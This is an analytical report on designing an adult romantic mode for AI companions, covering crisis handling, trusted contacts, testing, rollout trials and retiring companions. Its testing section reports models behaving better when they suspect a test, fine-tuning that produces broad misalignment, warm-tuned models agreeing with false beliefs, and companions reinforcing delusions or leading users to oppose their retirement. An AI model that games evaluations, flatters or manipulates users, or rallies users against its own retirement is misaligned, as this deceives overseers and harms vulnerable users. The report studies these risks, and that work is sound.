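In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a more cautious model, rather than changing only the voice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first described the router as a safeguard for acute distress, a much narrower category than emotional topics.

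Many paying customers were furious that OpenAI switched them from their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotional, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one user complained that the replacement was more limited and disrupted ongoing work, and asked for a way to opt out.

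These objections are stronger in a romance, where almost every message is emotional. A router with such a broad trigger would keep replacing Mara during ordinary love scenes. Switching one message at a time would also handle a real crisis poorly, because the user might get a careful answer about suicide and then have Mara answer the next message as a lover. An adult mode should switch models only for signs of danger, tell the user when it does, and keep the safer model in place until the danger has been dealt with.

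Using a second model has an advantage because it has not been instructed to act as if it loves the user. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a similar system, in which a chatbot designed for clinical use worked with an AI supervisor and a separate chatbot for assessing risk. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested it only on simulated patients. A safer model can still fail if it continues in the style of the hundreds of romantic messages before it, so a company would need to test it with the full conversation.

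### Asking directly and offering human help

Kaveladze and colleagues base their advice on programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to help people in crisis. These helpers ask directly about the danger, listen, and stay involved while connecting the person with further support. The system should therefore ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, whether they intend to act and whether they are safe right now.

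Chatbots often skip these questions. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists criticised seven chatbots for failing to assess risk properly, give clear directions or connect users with help. They found open-ended replies such as Replika's "there are many reasons to stick around" unhelpful. Character.AI's chatbot gave a hotline number, but only two messages after the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and without a link for calling it.

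A helpline number alone won't be enough for many people. More than half of Ajmani and colleagues' participants had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. The participants had chosen AI in a crisis and mostly liked it, so they may be unusually reluctant to call. The system could offer to help users practise the call, write a message to a friend or make a safety plan, as Kaveladze and colleagues suggest.

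Intimacy with an AI companion makes asking for help more embarrassing. One participant who had used Character.AI wrote, "It's too embarrassing saying 'I use AI for my traumatized brain'". A sexual relationship could be even harder to admit. The system should tell users that they can get help without mentioning Mara or showing anyone the chat. It could draft a message that says only, "I'm having thoughts of suicide and I don't want to be alone tonight."

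If the user says they might act soon, the system should urge them to contact emergency services and get another person to stay with them. It should keep talking with the user while they do this, because Moore and colleagues' logs show that a chatbot can fail badly when it goes along with a suicidal user.

### Deciding whether anyone else is told

In May 2026 OpenAI launched the trusted contact feature it had promised in February. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the contact must be an adult and must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a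 short message saying that self-harm came up, but does not see any of the chat.

This combines advance consent with human review, and both matter more when the conversation is erotic. The options differ in what they reveal and what happens if the system is wrong.

| Who finds out | What they may learn | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A contact chosen in advance | That the user may be at risk | A worried friend and an awkward conversation |
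| Company reviewers | The content of an intimate conversation | Strangers have read it unnecessarily |
| Emergency services | The user's identity, location and possible danger | Police or medics at the door, perhaps in front of family |

Human review reduces false alarms for families but exposes more conversations to staff. Suppose an adult mode has a million weekly users and 1,500 of them are at serious risk. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other users would produce 1,350 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones. If reviewers kept 90% of the correct alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, contacts would receive about 1,215 justified messages and 250 mistaken ones. Staff would have to review more than 6,300 conversations a week. These accuracy figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Reviewers should see only the messages they need, with sexual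 details removed where possible.

Unlike a notification from ChatGPT, one from a dedicated companion app known for AI girlfriends reveals that the user was in a romance, whatever the message says. Such an app should send notifications under a neutral name and show users the exact wording when they choose a contact. Users also need to be able to change the contact easily, since a partner they once trusted may later be the reason for the crisis.

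A company should contact emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when a trained person believes that someone's life is in immediate danger. The researcher Mehrotra points out in TribLive that society allows clinicians to restrict people's liberty to help them, whereas chatbots have no such responsibility. The company may not know where the user is, and a reviewer who has never met them could easily misread a dark sexual fantasy. But if the danger is clear and the user has no emergency contact, they could die if the company protects their privacy. The company should explain this exception before anyone turns on the mode.

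### When the romance may resume

If the user explains the message convincingly, for example by saying they were plotting a novel, the story can continue straight away. If they have had suicidal thoughts but have no plan and feel safe, the system could offer to keep talking plainly and leave the romance for another day. If they have a plan or might act soon, neither Mara nor the sexual content should return until the immediate danger has passed and the user has some human support.

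If someone loses their companion for a month after disclosing suicidal thoughts, they will learn to hide those thoughts from it. For the same reason, the system shouldn't bring Mara back as a reward for saying "I'm fine". It should say what will happen next, remain available in its plain voice, and check in briefly before the romance resumes. After that, Mara should avoid stories about dying together for some time. Nobody has tested how long such a pause should last.

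An adult mode should still perform the basic duties of crisis response by asking about danger and connecting people with human help. It also needs stronger monitoring and different ways of stepping out of role, rerouting conversations and notifying others. Several simulated tests provide moderate evidence that current companion apps handle crises badly, especially when they mirror a user in danger. The evidence for using a warm but plain voice is weak, and the rules for resuming the romance are based only on judgement.

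## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

An adult mode needs a model that accepts requests it used to refuse. Companies usually get one through further training, which can change more than the behaviour it targets. A model trained to go along with sexual requests might also become more likely to go along with a delusion or a suicide plan. The company therefore has to test the finished product as well as design its safeguards.

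### Side effects of teaching a model to say yes

Engadget reports that OpenAI's engineers struggled at this step to remove illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest. Allowing some explicit sex is harder than refusing all of it because, besides recognising that a scene is explicit, the model has to keep track of the characters' ages, relationships and consent, which the user may have described 200 messages earlier.

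A separate filter can provide some of the protection. In August 2026 OpenAI changed the main models in ChatGPT and published the test results in *GPT-5.6* (2026). On hard examples involving banned sexual content, 91.4% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules, down from 97.0% for the model it replaced. OpenAI tested the models alone, without the additional safeguard in ChatGPT that is meant to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. A company could relax a filter like this for verified adults and keep a second one for abusive scenarios. It would still have to train the model to write the permitted scenes, and neither filter would stop a companion from pleading with a user or confirming a delusion.

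Training a model to be affectionate can make it less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer replies. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a company that checked only those would have missed the problem.

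Other experiments show that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior elsewhere. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that even harmless training examples could somewhat weaken a model's refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. If training on erotica works the same way, the examples should make clear that an adult has asked for fiction.

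These experiments didn't involve erotica, and a love scene between adults isn't harmful in the way sabotaged code is. The side effects could be much smaller, but the company can't know without testing for them.

### Tests that talk back

OpenAI's first tests for emotional reliance and delusions used fixed conversations and graded only the last reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that GPT-5 scored 27.3% on psychosis and mania before an update and 92.6% after it. When models score that well, a test can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. A fixed conversation also can't show what would have happened if the model had answered differently ten messages earlier.

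In the newer tests, one AI model plays the user and another grades the replies, as in the tests of how companion apps respond to a crisis. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so a bad early answer can change the rest of the conversation.

Suppose a user tells Mara, an AI companion, that they have cancelled dinner with a friend, and Mara replies that she likes having the user to herself. Sixty messages later, the user says the friend has stopped calling, and Mara says it's the friend's loss. Later still, the user leaves their choir, and Mara suggests a film for the free evening. A grader who saw only one of these replies might pass it, but together the three replies encourage the user to withdraw from other people.

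OpenAI has started testing for this kind of build-up, using conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger typically isn't clear from any single message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. A romantic mode would need something similar, because a romance can last for months.

In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, published the largest independent test of this type. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions from at least eight companies' product lines, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check the 14 behaviours measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o,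 Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models encouraged suicide outright, but the models still wrote stories about suicide even when details suggested that the user was describing their own death. An adult mode consists largely of fiction, so it would invite more of the requests that these models handle worst.

Simulated users can't become dependent, lose sleep or fall in love, so tests with them measure how the companion behaves, not whether it harms anyone. A simulator built on a model that refuses erotica may also stop before reaching the scenes that most need testing.

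A model may also notice that a test user isn't real. In replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs that GPT-6 Astra suspected a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has published this rate for conversations with distressed users. If models behave better when they suspect a test, their test scores will overstate how well they behave with real users.

### What the August 2026 tests found

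OpenAI's August tests used adversarial simulated users. The table shows the share of replies that followed its rules.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Sol's only statistically significant decline was on self-harm, where the share of bad replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled poorly, so real users would get bad replies far less often.

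The percentages are shares of replies, but a person in crisis experiences a whole conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply 49% of the time with the June model and 88% of the time with Sol. The true figures are probably lower because failures are likely to cluster in the same few conversations. A company testing an adult mode should publish its failure rates both per reply and per conversation.

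When OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would investigate the disagreement. The online result is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had acknowledged in its GPT-5.1 system card that bad replies in sensitive situations are so rare, and its online experiments so small, that the measurements have wide error bars.

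Both results could be right. OpenAI describes its offline tests as close to a "worst case". They typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Sol could be as safe as its predecessor for most people but more dangerous for the few who have such conversations. People who use a companion romantically would probably have more of them, so the offline result should count for more in judging an adult mode than it did for ordinary ChatGPT.

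GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects, but the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from the GPT-5.6 models with the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, includes the simulated-user tests again and adds MentalHealthBench. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop this benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). It covers everyday problems, such as a difficult relationship, as well as emergencies, which makes it more relevant to dependence because dependence rarely looks like an emergency.

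The results also offer a little evidence on whether looser sexual rules weaken other safeguards. Luna's score on banned sexual content held up at 97.4%, but its self-harm score fell almost as far as Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had forecast in July that replies breaking the sexual content rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, while bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. So the two kinds of safeguard don't simply strengthen and weaken together. But OpenAI had trained all these models to avoid erotica, and a few more replies that break the rules are very different from training a model to write it.

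OpenAI made that forecast by taking real conversations with the previous model, having the new model rewrite the last reply and grading the result automatically. The method uses realistic messages and doesn't expose anyone to an untested model. But it replaces only one reply, so it can't show where the conversation would have gone next. It would also help little with a new adult mode, which has no past conversations to replay.

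### The same user in both modes

The most useful test would put the same simulated user into ordinary and adult mode and compare the replies. The conversation could be plain, affectionate or romantic in either mode, or sexually explicit in adult mode only, which makes seven conditions. Each should run at several lengths, perhaps 10, 100 and 400 messages, with the danger appearing near the end.

Every test user in danger should be paired with a harmless one who uses much the same language. One might say "I can't live without you" after giving away their possessions, while the other writes it in a story about a sailor's wife. A model that stops both conversations is reacting only to the wording and would be maddening to use.

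| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Plain chat with adult mode on or off | The new training or settings have weakened the model in general |
| The same romance with adult mode on or off | The mode weakens safeguards even without explicit scenes |
| Romantic and explicit scenes in adult mode | Sexual content itself hides danger or disrupts the response |
| Short and long conversations | The safeguards wear down over time |
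| A user in danger and the harmless double | The system can tell danger from fiction |

The company would need 12,600 conversations to cover 30 users and their doubles in seven conditions, at three lengths, with ten repeats of each combination. That is about a quarter of the number in Transluce's study. Adding users would be better than adding repeats, because conversations with the same invented person tend to go wrong in the same way.

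The company should set its launch limits before it sees any results. For example, it could decide that the share of suicidal users missed in adult mode may be at most one percentage point higher than in ordinary mode, that adult mode may interrupt no more than 5% of harmless romances, and that a single reply encouraging suicide will delay the launch. These numbers are a matter of judgement. The company should also decide in advance which result it will follow if simulated and online tests disagree, as they did in August. Otherwise people with a launch date to meet will be tempted to rely on whichever result favours launching.

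Even if a failure never occurs in *n* independent test conversations, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A thousand conversations without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.

### How many people a rollout needs

To find out whether the mode makes people dependent, the company could randomly give some adults access, keep others waiting, and compare the two groups. Statisticians usually plan such a trial so that it has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a real one of a given size (the power). If the rate of dependence is p₁ without the mode and p₂ with it:

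*people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose that 0.15% of people are dependent without the mode, again using OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment as a stand-in, and that the mode doubles this to 0.30%:

*7.84 × (0.0014978 + 0.0029910) / 0.0015² ≈ 15,600*

The difference between the rates is squared, so small effects require enormous trials.

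| Rate without the mode | Rate with the mode | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.30% | 15,600 |
| 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,100 |

The rise to 0.18% would still mean 300 more dependent people for every million users. OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, could detect that increase, but a companion app with 100,000 users could not. A small company that reports no increase in harm may therefore have too few users to detect one.

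A company could run a cheaper trial by measuring the problems in the last row, which are milder than serious dependence but could serve as an early warning. If about 5% of people say that a chatbot made them lose sleep or miss work in the past month, a trial of about 16,000 people in total would be large enough to detect a rise to 6%.

How the company measures dependence matters as much as how many people it studies. If its detector flags romantic language as dependence, just 15 extra false alarms per 10,000 users would produce the whole rise from 0.15% to 0.30%, even if nobody is harmed. The company should therefore ask both groups the same questions about sleep, work and friends, and have the serious cases assessed by someone who doesn't know which group each person is in.

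### Why volunteers make a poor comparison

Letting anyone join adult mode and comparing them with everyone else would be much easier, but self-selection could distort the result, as it may have done in the surveys of romantic users. Suppose that, with or without adult mode, 2% of lonely people and 0.05% of other people become dependent on a chatbot. If 5% of ordinary users are lonely, about 0.15% of ordinary users will be dependent. If 40% of the people who join adult mode are lonely, the figure there will be 0.83%, more than five times as high, even though the mode has no effect on dependence.

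The bias can also run the other way if people who have a bad experience quit before the survey. Comparing the same people before and after they join doesn't solve the problem, because many will join at a low point, perhaps after a break-up, and would have felt better in a few months anyway.

Offering the mode to a random half of all users would avoid these biases, but the people who declined it would dilute any effect. If only one in ten people took up the offer and dependence doubled among them, the rate in the whole group would rise from 0.15% to just 0.165%. Detecting that increase would take about 1.1 million people per group.

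A waiting list would work better. The company would enrol adults who had already asked for the mode and passed the age check, then randomly admit half of them at once and the rest after six months. Both groups would want an AI romance about equally, and nearly everyone admitted would use the mode. Some people on the waiting list would go to Replika or Grok, which could make the new mode look safer than it is, so the survey should cover use of other companions. To isolate the effect of explicit scenes, the company could also give the waiting group the same romance without them.

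### Deciding when to stop

The company will want to look at the results as they come in, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Someone who tests for a difference five times at the 5% level, at evenly spaced points, has about a 14% chance of finding one that isn't there. Medical researchers deal with this by setting the dates of the checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at the early ones.

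During a rollout, the company could stop admitting people on weaker evidence of harm than it would require to declare the mode safe, because a false alarm delays a product, while missed harm may leave people in danger. A sensible plan might admit 1,000 people, then 16,000, then 300,000, each time with a comparison group of the same size. People independent of the product team should decide whether each expansion goes ahead.

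Some events are too rare and too serious to monitor through statistics alone. If none of 15,600 people died by suicide, the true rate could still be about 190 per million. A single death wouldn't prove that the companion was responsible either, since some users of any large service will die by suicide. Investigators should examine every known death or suicide attempt, and the company should immediately stop admitting new users if the companion encouraged it or ignored a clear warning. Existing users could keep their companions, because taking them away carries its own risks.

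### Auditors and sexual logs

A company that profits from the mode shouldn't be the only one to judge it. Transluce's study shows how an outside audit can work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with the versions sold to developers. Apart from displaying crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the developer versions. Transluce published its transcripts, its simulated users and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so others can check its results and the terms it worked under.

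To test an adult mode, auditors would need verified adult accounts and access to the actual product, including its memory, filters and crisis response. They should also be free to choose their own test users, because a company that knows the test cases in advance can train the model to pass them.

These tests use simulated users, so auditors don't have to read anyone's private conversations. Finding out how the mode affects real people is harder. For its July forecast, OpenAI used conversations only from people who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. The same rule should apply to erotic chats, but people willing to share them are unlikely to be typical. Someone who is ashamed of the romance, or hiding it from a spouse, will probably refuse.

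Most monitoring does not require transcripts. The system could record that it asked a user about suicide, or that a user overrode their own time limit, without keeping what they wrote. Analysts would see weekly totals, with small groups left out so that nobody could identify their members. Consent to research should be separate from consent to the adult mode, and users who refuse it should not be penalized.

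Aggregate data can't explain why a safeguard failed, so investigators will sometimes need to read the conversations. They could ask the user for the relevant messages and delete them after the investigation. If the user has died, the family may look for answers in messages the user would not have wanted them to read. The company should therefore ask users when they join who may read their messages if they die.

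## Changing or withdrawing a romantic companion

A company that monitors its adult mode properly will eventually find something it has to fix. By then many users will be attached to their companions, and a stricter rule may change how a companion behaves or remove it. That can feel like a breakup, even to users who wouldn't have minded the same rule at launch.

### Replika in February 2023

The best-documented case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Replika tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role play for users everywhere, including adults who were paying for it. Companions that used to engage in sexual scenes now responded with "let's change the subject". Users described feeling rejected and heartbroken, and moderators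 on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated this change as a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't arrange but can use to compare people before and after. They analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Users went from writing about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change to 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor updates in general explain the increase.

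The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, only 34 clearly did, though 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Posts per day also quadrupled, so some of the increase may come from unhappy people who had rarely posted before, while contented users stayed quiet.

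On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let users return to their old companions, including erotic role play, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

### The same app with a different partner

The app and the accounts had never gone away, but De Freitas and colleagues think people mourned because they felt the original companion had gone. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale, users expected their mourning to be 8 if nothing changed and 51 if their companion turned cold. If the company also let them return to the old version, the figure was 39, so the offer removed only about a quarter of the added mourning. When the companion had not changed, the same offer raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect that it had.

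Improving a companion can also upset users. In a similar experiment with 302 users, expected mourning was 14 with no change, 21 if the companion became better at understanding them, and 40 if its new abilities let it love more than 600 other users at the same time. All these people were predicting how they would feel, and they may have been wrong. But a company that switches to a safer model should expect some users to experience a real improvement as a loss.

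### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI had similar trouble with ChatGPT, which it had never sold as a companion. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model and withdrew GPT-4o, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers after an outcry. In January 2026 it announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. Users had about two weeks' notice, and many campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o.

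*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas's team compared the August switch with the Replika change, using 54,861 Reddit posts. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both products said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health.

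The team concluded that Replika's users reacted more strongly than ChatGPT's. That may be right, but the size of the gap depends on the method. The daily counts in the 2024 paper imply that about 25% of Replika posts were negative before the change, not 13%. Using those counts, the share of negative posts rose by 13 percentage points, the same as for ChatGPT.

Some people were clearly grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and compared the old model to "a friend of my heart". Others in the same collection complained only that GPT-5 reasoned badly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted posts from the #keep4o campaign by theme and found 8,548 about people's experiences with the model. Its totals imply that about 8,800 were about OpenAI's conduct and whether users could trust the company. Users also discussed the notice period, the pace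 of the retirement and whether the replacements were ready, all of which a company can control.

It is less clear what had changed in the chatbot itself. Users called the newer models cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested the claim that the models had lost empathy and did not support it. Perhaps users were reacting to the loss of the chatbot's familiar manner, which an empathy score wouldn't measure.

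Paying users kept access to GPT-4o for about six more months because so many people loved it. This also prolonged a risk, since in Transluce's tests the model reinforced delusions or mania far more often than the newest models did. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warns that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. With a romantic companion, the users most at risk could be the ones who most strongly oppose changing or withdrawing it.

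### What the two cases can't show about sex

When Replika removed explicit content, it also changed how companions treated their users, so the grief that followed doesn't show that sex had made people attached. Only subscribers had erotic role play, yet people on the free version also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. The company may also have adjusted its filters several more times in the following weeks. A user who lost the sex, the flirting and a familiar personality in the same month can't tell researchers which loss mattered most.

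De Freitas and colleagues asked people to imagine different changes to a companion one at a time. People thought that losing erotic role play or becoming cold would each change who the companion was more than losing its facial expressions would. This suggests that sex can be an important part of a companion's identity for its user. It doesn't show that sex makes users more attached or more likely to become dependent.

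People mourned GPT-4o even though OpenAI had never opened an adult mode, so explicit content isn't necessary for this kind of grief. Whether it deepens the grief is unknown. Comparing the two forums won't answer that, because people who join a companion app differ from people who use ChatGPT, and because OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's change came as a surprise.

Grief does not prove dependence either. People mourn pets and friends who did them no harm, and participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt some separation distress even over a deliberately cold chatbot. As De Freitas told Boles, attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", but it leaves users vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

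### Ways to soften a change

Companies have tried several ways of managing these changes, mostly in a hurry.

| Measure | Who has tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | OpenAI gave two weeks in 2026; ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months | Some people will spend the time dreading the date |
| Gradual change | Nobody by design, though OpenAI kept GPT-4o beside its successors for six months | The most attached users may stay to the end |
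| Export of conversations | Character.AI | A transcript is not the companion |
| Farewell | No major platform | A tender goodbye could make leaving harder |
| Support for users at risk | Character.AI linked to help pages | People in trouble may not click a link |
| Transfer to a new owner | Character.AI | Private chats change hands |

None of these companies ran a controlled comparison, so nobody knows how much any of the measures helps. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is the best guide to designing them. It examines posts about the end of AI relationships on five Reddit forums, which made up about one in ten posts in its sample. People who saw their companion as most human tended to grieve most intensely. People who chose to leave showed a greater sense of closure than those whose companion the company had changed or removed, although leaving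 could still be painful. One married man, who played a prince with a devoted female knight, uninstalled the app because he was spending more and more time on it, and wrote that he felt "empty".

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix their companion. This seems to conflict with the finding that an option to go back reduces mourning, but the difference is probably whether the option actually exists. A button that restores the earlier version lets users decide whether to go back, while a vague promise to "listen to feedback" may keep them rewriting prompts. A company should say exactly what will change, on what date and whether it is permanent.

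How much notice a company should give depends on the reason for the change. If a companion has started encouraging suicide, the company has to act within hours and explain afterwards. If the company is replacing a model to save money, it can wait months. Gradual change is safest when users can see the steps, for example by trying the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks. Making a companion a little colder each day without telling users would leave them wondering what they had done wrong.

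An export lets users keep what they wrote with a companion, but it may not preserve the relationship. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites research in which people doubted whether a companion was still the same after moving to another platform. A user who rebuilds Mara elsewhere may also do so without her safeguards. Exported romances can contain sexual details, and somebody else may use the laptop where they are stored, so the company should offer an encrypted version and let people leave out the explicit scenes.

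A farewell should be optional, since more than half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial chose to leave without one. Mara could finish the story, recall some of what the user had enjoyed and wish them well with the people in their life. She shouldn't plead or promise to wait. She also shouldn't describe her ending as a death, since a suicidal user might want to follow her. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose companions with a built-in lifespan that users know about from the start. Many adults would find this unappealing, but it might suit some. Nobody has tested either idea on people losing a real companion.

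Support matters most for people who are already struggling. If someone has talked about suicide in the past week, the company could postpone an optional change to Mara's personality unless it's needed to keep them safe. Everyone else should at least get a message that acknowledges the loss as real and includes a way to contact a person.

### When the company fails

Good notice and a kind farewell both depend on the company staying solvent. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), said the service would keep running during a court-supervised sale but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. It reminded users they could export their data or delete their accounts, and linked to support resources. This was fairly good practice for a company in that position, but users spent seven weeks not knowing whether they would lose their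 companions.

On 2 December, Character.ai chose a buyer that plans to keep the platform open, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the price included $24.7 million in cash, that the deal covers 21 million user accounts, and that a court hearing is still to come.

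But a companion can hardly be preserved without its memories, which are the user's private conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general tried to block Character.AI's sale because the data includes the chats of about 2.1 million minors. The company had also tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, until a judge made it name the investment firm.

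An adult mode would have far more erotic chats and fewer chats from children. The company should therefore ask people when they join whether a future owner may have their conversations, and let them change their answer later. For those who say no, it should offer an export and then delete the data. It could also set aside enough money to run the service for perhaps three months after a bankruptcy, so that relationships don't end suddenly. A promise in the terms of service would be worth little unless the money were set aside, because creditors will want whatever the company has left.

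### Settling the limits before launch

Restricting a companion does the least harm before anyone loves it. Users lose nothing from a ban on bedtime pleading if Mara has never done it, but if she has done it every night for a year, some will read its absence as indifference. Restoring a removed feature isn't a full remedy either. When Replika did this, it left out newer users, and the others had already spent seven weeks without the feature.

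Loosening restrictions later should harm users less than tightening them, although the experiment on improvements suggests it still does some harm. Someone who likes Mara's shyness may not want her to turn explicit after an update. The company can avoid most of this by making each new freedom a setting that is off by default. If the company starts strict, some adults will miss out on things that wouldn't have harmed them and others will go to a looser app, but these losses are easier to reverse than a forced breakup.

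No company will foresee every problem, so it should also build the mode so that repairs stay small. If the content restrictions, relationship rules and crisis rules are separate, engineers can fix how the system handles suicide without changing how Mara says good morning. A staged rollout also helps, because a mistake found among the first 1,000 users disrupts far fewer relationships than one found among 300,000.

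An adult mode needs stronger transition measures than ordinary chat, where a new model is mostly an inconvenience. The evidence that abrupt changes distress attached users is moderate, since it combines two real events with experiments on imagined ones. The evidence for any particular remedy is weak. The best-supported remedy is letting users return to the old version, but a company can't offer that if the old version was dangerous.
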